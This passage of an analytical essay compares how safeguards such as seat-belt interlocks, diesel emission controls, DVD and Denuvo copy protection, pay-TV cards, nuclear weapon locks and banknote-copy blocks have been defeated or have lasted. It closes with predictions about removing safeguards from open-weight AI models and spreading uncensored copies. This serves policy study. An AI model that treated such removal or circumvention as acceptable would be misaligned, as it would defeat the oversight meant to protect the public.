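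Inspection affects an owner's decision to tamper far more than federal enforcement does. The inspector general's office notes that EPA cannot stop people from using vehicles that have already been tampered with, but states might be able to. In California, owners could not renew their registration without passing inspection. State law normally capped the cost of required repairs at $50, but not for tampered equipment. For an owner in a state with thorough inspection, p in B > C + pF is perhaps 0.43 every two years, and F includes the cost of buying the equipment back. In a state without inspection, p is close to zero.

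Delete tunes make inspection harder because they suppress fault codes, so an inspector who only plugs a reader into the diagnostic system may find none. The inspector can still see a hollow pipe where the filter should be by looking under the truck.

### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

EPA had made owner-fitted devices an investigative priority during Donald Trump's first term, and prosecutors were still bringing criminal cases in 2025. This began to change that summer, when Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner convicted of tampering, argued on appeal that tampering with diagnostic software could be a civil violation but not a crime, because the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain the software. In November Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison.

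In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop pursuing such charges and drop pending cases, before the appeals court had ruled on Coiteux's argument. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. EPA's enforcement chief also ended criminal investigations of software tampering, although an internal EPA memo had rejected the legal theory on the ground that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards both when new and in everyday use. The Justice Department's stated reasons included efficient use of resources and avoiding "overcriminalization" (National Law Review, *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering*, 2026).

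Companies that had already been prosecuted benefited too. In March a court granted an unopposed request to end the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts and cancel its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company. In July Trump pardoned nine more people, including the owner of the remote business with the $4.3 million in revenue.

Selling and installing defeat devices remains illegal, and EPA can still seek civil penalties. But under this administration sellers no longer risk prison, and they can treat a fine as a business cost. Truck owners already faced negligible federal risk, so they will notice the change mainly if more sellers return and prices fall. Will Humble, a former director of Arizona's health department, told Reichley that a later president could reverse the policy because the law has not changed.

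Changing the trucks could matter more, and in July 2026 EPA proposed abolishing the power cut that follows when a diesel runs out of exhaust fluid. Wolfe (2026), in the trade-press article *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, calls the power cut "troublesome". Truckers complain that a faulty sensor can trigger it in a truck with plenty of fluid, the kind of false alarm that gave people a reason to disable seat-belt interlocks.

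Eight environmental groups replied in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that the power cut is the main way to make owners comply, and that removing it would encourage tampering. They calculated that if just 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra NOx between 2027 and 2055 would total 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. The 2 per cent is an assumption, and nobody knows how many owners would stop buying the fluid.

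EPA had not issued a final rule by 16 November 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026). Without the power cut, an owner could let the diesel exhaust fluid tank run dry and keep driving without paying for a delete tune. Tampering might then become rarer while pollution increased.

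## Copy protection and the crack that everyone can copy

Copy protection is the closest of the older cases to AI. People who break the protection on films and games usually publish the result for anyone to download, so one person's work serves everybody, as it does with an uncensored AI model. Sellers of delete tunes, by contrast, usually lock each file to one truck, so every owner has to pay for the removal.

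### The customer gets the key too

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what customers can do with a film, song, book or program they have paid for. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes the usual arrangement:

1. The seller encrypts the file, so that nobody can use it without a key.
2. The seller sends the key separately, in a licence encrypted for one customer's player.
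3. The licence also lists what the customer may do, such as how many times to play the file.
4. The player, which may be a program or a device, recovers the key, unlocks the file and enforces the rules.

Ordinary encryption keeps a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient. With digital rights management (DRM), the seller wants to restrict the recipient. The player needs the key to show the film, so the manufacturer has to put the key, however well hidden, in a device the customer owns.

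Even a perfectly hidden key would not protect films and music from copying, because people can record the picture and sound as they play. The Polish research institute IBS (2020) points out that games are harder to copy because they respond to the player, so a recording is not enough and somebody has to break into the program's code.

Since the early days of home computers, hobbyists have gone through programs with a debugger, a tool for examining software as it runs, and removed the calls to the copy-protection routines. Many did it for sport and competed to be first. Anderson recalls that even paying customers often got an unprotected version, because it was easier to back up and often more reliable. Like the malfunctioning seat-belt interlock, the protection gave law-abiding people a reason to remove it.

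### DVDs

Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the electronics industry added a content scrambling system, CSS, at the last minute. CSS used 40-bit keys, which were short enough to satisfy US export rules. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, but design flaws reduced the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption.

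A better cipher would probably have lasted longer, but every DVD player would still have contained the means to unlock a disc. Some people also had a reason other than piracy to break CSS. The DVD consortium required makers of player software to disguise their code, which ruled out open-source players. Users of Linux, an open-source operating system, therefore had to break CSS or switch to Windows to watch DVDs on their computers. They were in the same position as a machine setter whose machine has no set-up mode.

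Industry lawyers won injunctions against people who put DeCSS online. Many people saw this as censorship and spread the code further, on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but an appeals court acquitted him in 2003.

The film industry profited from DVDs anyway. According to Anderson, Disney was making most of its money from them by 2008. In the format's early years, sending a film to a friend took hours on a home connection, and disk space was expensive. Anyone could get the program that broke the copy protection, but using it was tedious enough that most people kept buying discs.

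### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft researchers argued that this pattern was general. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

- Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
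- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users.

If all three hold, somebody will release an unprotected copy of any popular work, and it will reach everyone who wants it. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection has to be perfect to work at all.

Biddle and colleagues also described a system as "break once, break everywhere" if defeating one player shows people how to defeat the rest, as it did with CSS. A stronger system makes attackers start again with each player, and updates can fix weaknesses that attackers have found. But neither protects a film that somebody has already unlocked, because the unlocked copy plays on any device and updates can't reach it. An uncensored model is like that unlocked film because it no longer depends on anything the developer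 controls.

The argument depends on how well people can share. Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that if the darknet consisted of isolated groups of friends, even weak protection would be highly effective, because each group would need to make its own crack. File-sharing networks connected the groups through a search index, and lawyers had most success when they attacked the index. Napster left the music on its users' computers but ran a central index of who had what, and lawsuits closed it down. Later networks had no central index, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, which gave lawyers a manageable number of people to pursue.

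### One success is enough

Suppose that N holders try to remove a safeguard and each succeeds with probability p. (In the earlier inequality, p was the chance of getting caught.) Each holder fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.0001 and N = 100,000, we can expect about ten people to succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or over 99.99 per cent.

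The next table compares this with trucks, where each removal causes separate harm. N is still 100,000, and the assumed extra pollution is one ton of nitrogen oxides per truck, roughly EPA's average.

| Chance that each holder succeeds | Trucks: expected extra pollution | Copyable removal: chance that everyone can have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 tons | 99.995% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 tons | 99.3% |
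| 1 in 100,000 | 1 ton | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 tons | 9.5% |

Making removal twice as hard halves the pollution from trucks, but it hardly changes the chance that someone will find a removal method that everyone can copy. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, the developer has to make each person about a hundred times less likely to succeed.

The formula makes the defender's position look somewhat worse than it is. Holders' attempts are not independent, because they face the same lock and use much the same techniques. If no known technique works, all 100,000 people fail. N should also count only the people who seriously try, and there can be far fewer of them than customers. If only two people have the skill and patience, and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a crack is 19 per cent.

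The formula also leaves out time. A safeguard with a 5 per cent chance of being broken each week has a 54 per cent chance of lasting 12 weeks and a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year. Whether it is worth having depends on how useful a 12-week delay would be.

### What a delay is worth to a game publisher

Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells protection for PC games. It ties each copy of a game to the buyer's computer and builds its checks into the game's code so that crackers cannot simply cut them out. The company does not promise lasting protection, and its sales director, Elmar Fischer, has said that the focus is on initial sales (Kaczmarek, 2019). In PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016), a developer named Ismail describes the customer's choice as "do you want to play now, or do you want to play free?"

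William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue a game keeps when its crack is delayed. He studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earned about 20 per cent less in total than it would have uncracked. The loss was about 5 per cent if the crack came after six weeks, and close to zero if it came after twelve.

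Comparing cracked with uncracked games could mislead if crackers attacked the most popular games first, because those games might sell better than the others despite piracy. Volckmann therefore checked whether a game's features predicted how soon it was cracked. Price and user ratings did not, according to heise's *Games*, and neither did genre or popularity, according to TechSpot. He concluded that the timing was close to random, which makes it a natural experiment in which chance exposed some games to piracy early and others late. The difference in revenue between cracked and uncracked games of the same age can then be used to estimate what the crack cost.

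With only 86 games, though, the analysis could miss a moderate pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that the finding applies to games that interested cracking groups, and nobody can measure that interest directly.

A bigger weakness is that Volckmann had no sales figures, because publishers keep them private. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he estimated sales from the number of new Steam reviews combined with average player counts. Reviews are a good substitute if the same share of buyers writes one before and after a crack. If one buyer in 50 always writes a review, a 20 per cent fall in reviews means a 20 per cent fall in sales.

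But a crack may change who buys, so that reviews fall by more than sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has 1,000 buyers a week. A hundred are enthusiasts, of whom 20 write a review, and 9 of the other 900 buyers also write one. If a crack leads 50 of the enthusiasts to pirate the game, sales fall by 5 per cent, but reviews fall from 29 to 19, or by 34 per cent. The player counts may correct part of such an error. The decline in losses from week to week is probably more reliable than the 20 per cent loss, because a bias could produce that decline only if it shrank over time.

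Consistent with the finding, Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix are among the publishers that use Denuvo at launch and remove it months later, according to TechSpot. Removing it also pleases paying customers, who complain about activation limits and slower games, although Denuvo denies that its software affects performance.

Imperfect copy protection can therefore be worth having, contrary to the conclusion in the Freedom to Tinker post, for as long as it keeps N small and delays the crack. A delay helps game publishers because they make most of their money in the first few weeks. Instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in the thirteenth week as in the first, so an AI developer would benefit from a similar delay only if somebody used the time to prepare defences.

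### How long Denuvo lasts in 2026

Denuvo's record has swung back and forth, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*:

| Period | How long protection held |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 launch | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half, with crackers close to giving up |
| 2017 | Often broken on the day of release |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
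| 2020–2025 | Most games never cracked, the rest well after release |
| Early 2026 | Sometimes broken within hours |

During the long period before 2026 when few Denuvo cracks appeared, apparently only two crackers, known as Empress and voices38, were working on it. In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a new method with documentation explaining how it worked, and other people soon applied it to more games.

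The method uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return the answers a legitimate copy would produce. A traditional crack changes the game's code, but this method leaves the game mostly intact and supplies a false signal, like the weight on a steering wheel.

A bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of the game's release, and pirated copies of *Crimson Desert* circulated on its first day. By the spring, HotHardware relayed reports that people could crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game except virtual reality games. Denuvo's owner promised a countermeasure, and one game, *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, remained protected for a few days, TechSpot reported. Traditional cracks took longer. Outlook Respawn reported that voices38 needed just over a month to crack *Resident Evil Requiem*.

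On Volckmann's estimates, a bypass on the first day would wipe out nearly all of Denuvo's value. The real loss may be smaller because, although anyone can copy the bypass for free, using it is risky. Players have to switch off much of Windows' built-in security and give complete control of the computer to a program made by anonymous pirates. The makers themselves warn users to turn the security features back on after playing. In the terms of the inequality, C is low in money and effort but includes this serious risk, so some people will prefer to buy the game or wait for a traditional crack.

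Their waits have become shorter over the year. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 worked faster over the summer and released five cracks on one day in September.

### Pay television

Satellite broadcasters had the same basic problem as DVD makers, since subscribers needed a key to unscramble the picture, which came from a smartcard in their receiver. In the 1990s pirates took the cards apart, worked out how they functioned and sold clones within months of each new issue. Anderson writes that by mid-1995 Sky, the main satellite broadcaster in Britain, was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards.

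Replacing every card cost several dollars per subscriber, so operators did it at most once a year. In between, they sent instructions over the air that genuine cards processed correctly and clones got wrong. A system called Eurocrypt could also cut off one compromised card cheaply. Suppose pirates have cloned one card out of ten million, and the operator wants to send a new master key to everybody else:

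1. The operator divides the subscribers into two halves. All the cards in the half without the compromised card share a group key, so a single message delivers the new master key to five million people.
2. It divides the remaining half in the same way and sends a message to the quarter of subscribers without the compromised card.
3. It carries on until only the compromised card is left. It also replaces the group keys that this card knew, which takes extra messages.

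The whole process takes fewer than 50 messages. At about ten messages a second, the operator can send them in about five seconds, whereas messaging ten million subscribers individually would take more than 11 days.

Some subscribers also used "blockers", programs that stopped the operator's messages from reaching the card, so that they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. But the operators eventually won. They built secret algorithms into the cards' chips, which left only a handful of laboratories able to attack the cards, and they hired many of those laboratories as consultants. They also sued the main commercial pirates or had them jailed.

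The operators reduced N to a handful. It also helped them that a cloned card is a physical object that somebody has to make, advertise and post. Chris Cary, a British pirate who had paid $105,000 to have Sky's card reverse engineered, ran a sales office in Dublin, and Sky's consultants got a spy into it. Sky then brought a private prosecution, and a court convicted Cary.

### Consoles and online games

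A games console is harder to defeat than a DVD player because it does not contain everything needed to get round its lock. The console runs only programs that carry a valid digital signature. The manufacturer creates signatures with a secret key it keeps, and the console contains a different key that can only check them. Taking the console apart therefore does not reveal how to sign a pirated game.

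People have still found flaws that make the console skip the check. If exploiting a flaw requires soldering a chip into each console, the method spreads one job at a time, like a truck modification. If it needs only software, anyone can copy it, but the manufacturer can fix the flaw in an update and require that update for new games and online play. The manufacturer can also use its servers to check for signs of modification and ban the console or account.

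A ban, like the lockout in a Tesla, is a penalty enforced through the product without a court. Players cannot easily avoid it by staying anonymous, because they have to connect to the company's servers to play online. Owners who never go online have much less to fear, and the manufacturer cannot force an update on them.

Makers of online games go further and run a critical part of the game's logic on their own servers. They can give the rest of the program away, because a copy is of little use without the server. Anderson says that companies need to put critical code somewhere uncopiable, because otherwise "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually". Much of the software industry has since moved to subscriptions, partly because customers who use a program over the internet never have a complete copy to crack.

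Cheating remains a problem because part of the game still runs on the player's computer. Some shooting games send every player's position to every player's computer and rely on the program there to hide opponents behind walls. Players alter the program to make the walls transparent, or use "aimbots" that aim for them. The server cannot prevent this directly because it has already sent the information, but it can check for implausibly good results afterwards.

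### What section 1201 achieved

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Section 1201 prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and also prohibits making or distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. The Clean Air Act likewise separately prohibits removing an emission control and selling the parts to do it.

The law works best against businesses that are easy to find and have something to lose. It keeps circumvention tools out of ordinary shops and discourages companies from using them. Biddle and colleagues expected this, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. Companies have also used the law for purposes that have little to do with piracy. Anderson notes that they have used the DMCA and similar European laws to stop customers from refilling printer cartridges or repairing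 broken devices.

It did not stop DeCSS, and a current case shows how hard it is to enforce against one anonymous person. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California in September 2026. The company asked for damages and an order against circumventing its protection in any past, present or future game. The cracker replied on Reddit that everything would continue as normal.

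Tagliaferri reports in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that DenuvOwO, a group that had been releasing many hypervisor bypasses, responded to the lawsuit by announcing that it was closing. The closure may slow bypasses for new games, although MKDev's documentation is still available to anyone who wants to take over.

Denuvo has not found voices38. The court allowed it to demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that Reddit refused, Discord had too little data to help, and the Steam accounts did not reveal who voices38 is. Both Sobiraj and Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, note that one of the Steam accounts disappeared on the day the court approved the demands. Denuvo has asked for an extension until 15 March 2027 to try email and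 internet providers, a file-sharing site and the cracker's cryptocurrency addresses. voices38 was still releasing cracks in late November.

The EPA had an easier task with delete tunes, because the sellers collected payments and kept invoices, and each new truck needed another sale. If Denuvo identifies voices38 and wins, the court can stop one skilled person from cracking more games, but the 26 games in the complaint will remain available to anyone with a copy of the crack.

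## The conditions under which safeguards lasted

Most of the safeguards in the older cases lost much of their effect within a few years. Two others have stayed in use for decades: the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, and the blocks that stop scanners and image software from copying banknotes. The locks seem to have lasted because hardly anyone gets close to a nuclear weapon, and armed guards watch those who do. The banknote blocks seem to have lasted because few people want to copy banknotes, even though anyone with a scanner can try.

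### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s because it worried about weapons stationed at allied bases. The first locks were fairly exposed, so designers later put them deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach them without taking the weapon apart.

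*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, says that some weapons also have an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. A thief who forced the lock would have a broken weapon. Not every weapon has every feature.

The handbook gives far more space to guards and staff than to the lock. Officials investigate each person's background, health and qualifications before that person works near the weapons unescorted, and repeat the evaluation periodically. At least two screened people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to notice the other doing something wrong.

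The lock has to hold only until the guards regain control. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines the whole set of measures as "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. Experts disagree about how long the delay would be. The question became urgent in July 2016, when the Turkish government responded to a failed coup by cutting power for nearly a week to Incirlik, an air base where the United States reportedly stores about 50 nuclear bombs. In *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, Rofer (2016), who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 35 years, guessed that thieves might defeat the lock within weeks or months. Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes* quotes Eric Schlosser, who wrote a book on nuclear accidents, as saying that people with the right tools and training could do it in a few hours.

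Even if the shorter estimate is right, the thieves would have to work on the lock while US and NATO forces used deadly force to get the weapon back, as Woolf (2016) points out in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress. Woolf therefore considers success extremely unlikely, even with an insider's help. But in 2008 a US Air Force review concluded that "most" storage sites in Europe fell short of the Defense Department's security standards, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

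The best-known lapse involved the launch crews the safeguard was supposed to control. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the code that enabled Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

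In reply, Blair (2015) quoted an instruction to crews in a 1973 technical manual to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. He also quoted the Air Force command's own history for 1977, which records a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. These sources make his account the more convincing one. Whatever the digits were, the crews had the code in the room with them. The code was a control on the missile system, not a lock inside the warhead, and Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, criticised Blair for confusing the two.

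From 1977 the crews had to wait for the code to arrive with a launch order. The Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members on duty take a nap, so it could no longer rely on each of them to watch the other. According to Blair, crew members had already been napping on duty before the change.

Military commanders had a motive to keep the code handy, because without it a crew that lost contact with headquarters in a war could not have fired its missiles. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes an "always-never dilemma" in which political leaders wanted the weapons to be available always, even after a surprise attack, but never to go off without authorisation. Many measures that served one aim harmed the other.

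No US nuclear weapon is known to have been detonated without authorisation. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works but weak evidence that the lock does, because there is no public record of anyone stealing a weapon and trying to bypass the lock.

### Blocks on copying banknotes

Colour photocopiers were the first machines to block the copying of banknotes. Many countries print a pattern of small circles on their banknotes, and a copier that detects the pattern will not print (Murdoch, 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). Home scanners and printers then became good enough for small-scale counterfeiting. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a system for personal computers, which was developed by the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group that now has 36 members.

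The system relies on a digital watermark, a pattern in the note's artwork that software can recognise. When someone tries to copy a protected note, the machine or program stops and displays a message. Manufacturers adopt the system voluntarily. The central banks gave them the code free of charge, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), and it appeared in the image editor Photoshop in October 2003.

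Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested the currency detector from outside by automatically generating altered images and recording which ones the software refused to open. He could not produce a false alarm, but the detector seemed to let some images of banknotes through. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had rejected earlier versions because they raised too many false alarms. NHTSA had no comparable customer to satisfy before it required the seat-belt interlock.

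Honest users occasionally run into the block. In a statement reproduced in Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money*, Adobe acknowledged that it stops people from scanning their own banknotes for any purpose. US law allows some one-sided colour reproductions of banknotes, so the software blocks a few legal uses. But most people who edit photographs never open a picture of a banknote, and CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* say these users will notice no difference in performance.

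The banknote detection system is quite weak as a lock. In 2004 a columnist tried the banknotes he had at home in Photoshop, which recognised the new $20 bill and several euro and Canadian notes but missed older US designs and the English £5 and £10 notes, according to The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin collectors. Murdoch also thought that someone could probably disable the check in the software fairly easily, and the altered program would be easy to copy. Even so, the central banks still use the system after more than two decades. They renewed the contract for the watermark two years early, and it now runs to the end of 2029, according to Currency News.

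The copying block has clearly lasted, but nobody has published evidence of how much counterfeiting it prevents. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes, one of the lowest levels ever. The bank doesn't credit the copying blocks for this, and euro notes have other protections that a scanner cannot reproduce, such as features people check by touching and tilting the note.

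### The cases compared

In this table, "outside check" means that somebody who doesn't gain from the removal is likely to notice it.

| Safeguard | Motive to defeat it | Cost of removal | Copyable removal? | Outside check? | How it fared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 seat-belt interlock | Comfort and convenience at every start | A few minutes | No | No | A third of drivers had a disabled one; Congress repealed it after 14 months |
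| Interlocked doors on machines | Speed and a clear view; sometimes the job requires it | About 12 minutes | No | Seldom; employers often tolerate it | 45.4% of respondents reported frequent or permanent defeat |
| Light barriers and similar devices | Weaker | Varies | No | Seldom | 14.9% reported the same |
| Steering-wheel attention monitor | Freedom to look away | A weight or a nudge | No, but the trick is easy to learn | Seldom | Drivers learned to satisfy it without paying attention |
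| Breath-test lock | Driving after drinking | Finding another car or a sober helper | No | Yes | Rearrests fell by about two-thirds while it was installed |
| Diesel emission controls | Power, fuel and maintenance costs | Up to thousands of dollars | Partly; sellers restrict copying | In some states | Owners removed them from perhaps 15% of newer pickups |
| Restrictor against leaded petrol | A few cents a gallon | A funnel | No | Seldom | Easy to bypass until leaded petrol disappeared |
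| DVD encryption | Free films; playing discs on Linux | Almost nothing after 1999 | Yes | No | Failed permanently |
| Denuvo game protection | Free games | A download, with some risk | Yes | No | Held for anything from hours to years |
| Pay-television cards | Free channels | The price of a pirate card | Partly; each clone is an object | Yes | Operators eventually won |
| Game logic on a company's server | Cheating; playing without paying | Rebuilding the missing part | Only after someone rebuilds it | Yes | Hard to copy, though cheating continues |
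| Nuclear weapon locks | Theft; for the military, readiness | Hours to months, under attack | No | Yes | No known unauthorised detonation |
| Banknote-copying blocks | Almost none for most people | Probably low | Yes | No | In use for over 20 years |

No single column in the table explains why some safeguards lasted and others didn't. The banknote block is easy to remove, others can copy the method, and nobody checks whether it has been removed, yet it has lasted because so few people want to remove it. Drivers have a strong motive to defeat breath-test locks, but the locks still prevent most repeat offences, mainly because somebody reads the log. A safeguard can apparently last without meeting one of the conditions below if it meets another strongly enough.

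### Five conditions

A safeguard lasts longer if it barely inconveniences honest users. They usually far outnumber the people it is meant to stop, so if it annoys them, they create most of the demand for removal and most of the political pressure against it. The best evidence comes from the German factories, where the same respondents reported defeated doors about three times as often as defeated light barriers. Similarly, in a 1978 national survey cited by the Transportation Research Board, Americans favoured automatic crash protection two to one over measures that would force them to buckle up. But a safeguard can also survive because it does nothing, like the eight-second belt reminder.

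Safeguards are also more likely to last when they sense the dangerous thing itself. A weight can imitate a hand on a steering wheel because the car measures turning force, not attention. Some nuclear weapons contain a sensor that keeps the arming circuit from working until it detects the accelerations of a real flight, which are much harder to imitate than a hand. The banknote detector has an unusual advantage because central banks design both the detector and the notes it looks for, whereas dangerous questions to an AI model carry no built-in mark to detect. Direct sensing probably matters most where people have a strong motive to defeat the safeguard, because the banknote detector has lasted even though it misses some notes.

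If a method of removing a safeguard can be copied, one person's success lets everyone else remove it too. Defeating the lock on one nuclear weapon would not unlock the next, and each would-be thief would need to get past the guards again. DVD encryption failed everywhere once a single program for breaking it was in circulation. The banknote block lasted even though its removal could be copied, which suggests that copying does little damage if almost nobody wants a copy. For a safeguard that many people dislike, though, whether the removal can be copied is perhaps the most important of the five conditions.

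For a safeguard to last, somebody other than the holder has to check it, and that person must not profit from its removal. A factory supervisor who also wants more output is the wrong choice. In DGUV's later survey, 50.7 per cent of respondents said that somebody in their company had defeated a safeguard with a superior's knowledge. Missile crews who kept their own enabling code had nobody to stop them except each other. Breath-test locks and pay television had outside supervisors who could withdraw the licence or the signal. Such checks last only as long as someone will pay for them and act on the results, as the US retreat in 2026 from prosecuting diesel tampering shows.

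The last condition is that the dangerous function is missing rather than locked. Someone who breaks a lock gets the function at once, but someone who finds it missing has to build it or get it elsewhere, which can take far more skill. Fuel switching ended because leaded petrol disappeared, and the Air Force did something similar in 1977 when it took the code out of the launch centres. Removing a function also takes it away from honest users, and it works poorly if the missing part is easy to get from another source. Fuel switching would have continued if one petrol company in three had gone on selling leaded fuel.

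### Six predictions for AI

A hosted model meets more of these conditions than an open-weight model, which meets few. Six predictions follow, any of which could be wrong.

1. **Demand for removal rises where refusals block ordinary work.** If two models are equally popular and capable, the one that declines more harmless requests should attract more uncensored copies. If people want uncensored models almost entirely for forbidden purposes, refusal rates on harmless requests should make little difference.

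2. **One removal serves many users.** A small number of people should produce most of the uncensored models, and most users should download one without ever modifying a model themselves.

3. **Locks inside open weights delay removal but do not prevent it.** A nuclear lock gains time for guards to arrive, but nobody is on the way to recover a downloaded model. The person attacking the lock can take as long as necessary and start again from a fresh copy after each failure. A popular open-weight model whose lock held for several years against skilled attackers would count heavily against this prediction.

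4. **Missing knowledge outlasts locked knowledge.** After the same amount of further training, a model that never learned something dangerous should recover less of that ability than a model that learned it and was taught to refuse. The advantage should shrink if the holder can easily supply the missing material, like a driver who still has access to leaded petrol.

5. **Safeguards on servers last longer.** People will still find prompts that get past a hosted model's safeguards. But the developer can fix the model for everyone at once, so any one method should stop working sooner than an uncensored copy does. The prediction covers only models that stay on the server. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, the model becomes as exposed as any other download.

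6. **Law moves sellers more than holders.** Companies and hosting sites have addresses, customers and something to lose. A ban on distributing uncensored models should therefore make them harder to find, but should have little effect on people who already have one. US enforcement against delete tunes followed the same pattern.

The third and fourth predictions are the most informative, because developers are working on both kinds of protection and could show that the older cases are a bad guide to AI safeguards. The second prediction is unlikely to fail, because it nearly describes how software spreads.

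### Limits of the analogy

Failed safeguards are better documented than successful ones. NHTSA studied Autopilot through its crashes, and the German inspectors described only machines with defeated guards. Nobody writes a report when a scanner blocks a copy of a banknote. Successful safeguards are also more often kept secret. The US government classifies the details of nuclear locks, and a Federal Reserve spokeswoman told Route Fifty that confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many companies used the banknote software. The cases therefore probably make safeguards in general look less durable than they are.

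Nuclear locks and banknote blocks don't correct this bias, since they appear here because they lasted. Five conditions that fit 13 cases are also easy to find after the fact. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, because the people and the product stay roughly the same while the safeguard changes. The comparison of factory doors with light barriers supports the condition about honest users. The randomised trials of breath-test locks support the condition about outside checks, although they tested the lock and the supervision together. The end of fuel switching supports the condition about absence. The other two conditions deserve less confidence because they depend more on comparing products that differ in many ways.

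A second objection is that drivers who disabled the seat-belt interlock risked mainly themselves, as did most machine operators, whereas an AI model without safeguards may harm people who have never used it. This could make removal more common, because a selfish holder has even less reason to keep a safeguard that protects only strangers, or less common, because a decent holder may have more. Diesel owners and repeat drink-drivers are a closer match because they endangered other people, and that danger did not restrain them enough. The difference may help AI safeguards politically. Congress repealed the belt interlock as an intrusion into private life, but breath-test locks, which protect everyone on the road, have not provoked a comparable backlash.

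The most serious objection is that a safeguard can succeed even if some owners remove it. EPA estimates that owners have removed the emission controls from 15 per cent of newer diesel pickups, but the other 85 per cent still keep a great deal of pollution out of the air. The harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of trucks without controls, so every truck that keeps them helps. NRDC and its allies calculated that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without exhaust fluid, total emissions of nitrogen oxides through 2055 would rise by up to 38 per cent, and that if 20 per cent did so, they would rise by up to 372 per cent.

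That reasoning can break down where a single misuse is catastrophic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who wants to cause a disaster with a model's help has a 1 per cent chance of managing it without a safeguard, and that the safeguard independently stops a given share of them:

| People who try | No safeguard | Safeguard stops 85% | Safeguard stops 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% chance of a disaster | 1.5% | 0.01% |
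| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 78% | 1% |

A safeguard that stops 85 per cent of the people who try to cause a disaster removes most of the danger if ten people try, but if a thousand try, a disaster is still more likely than not. So whether an imperfect safeguard is worth having depends on how many people would try and how hard the rest of the task is, and nobody knows either well.

The table also overstates the protection that safeguards give on models that people can download, for two reasons. First, the 85 per cent in the diesel figures are owners who left their trucks alone, and many of them had no wish to change them. People planning an attack would be much more likely to try to remove a safeguard. Second, the calculation assumes that each person has to defeat the safeguard separately, but once somebody publishes an uncensored copy, the safeguard may stop nobody.

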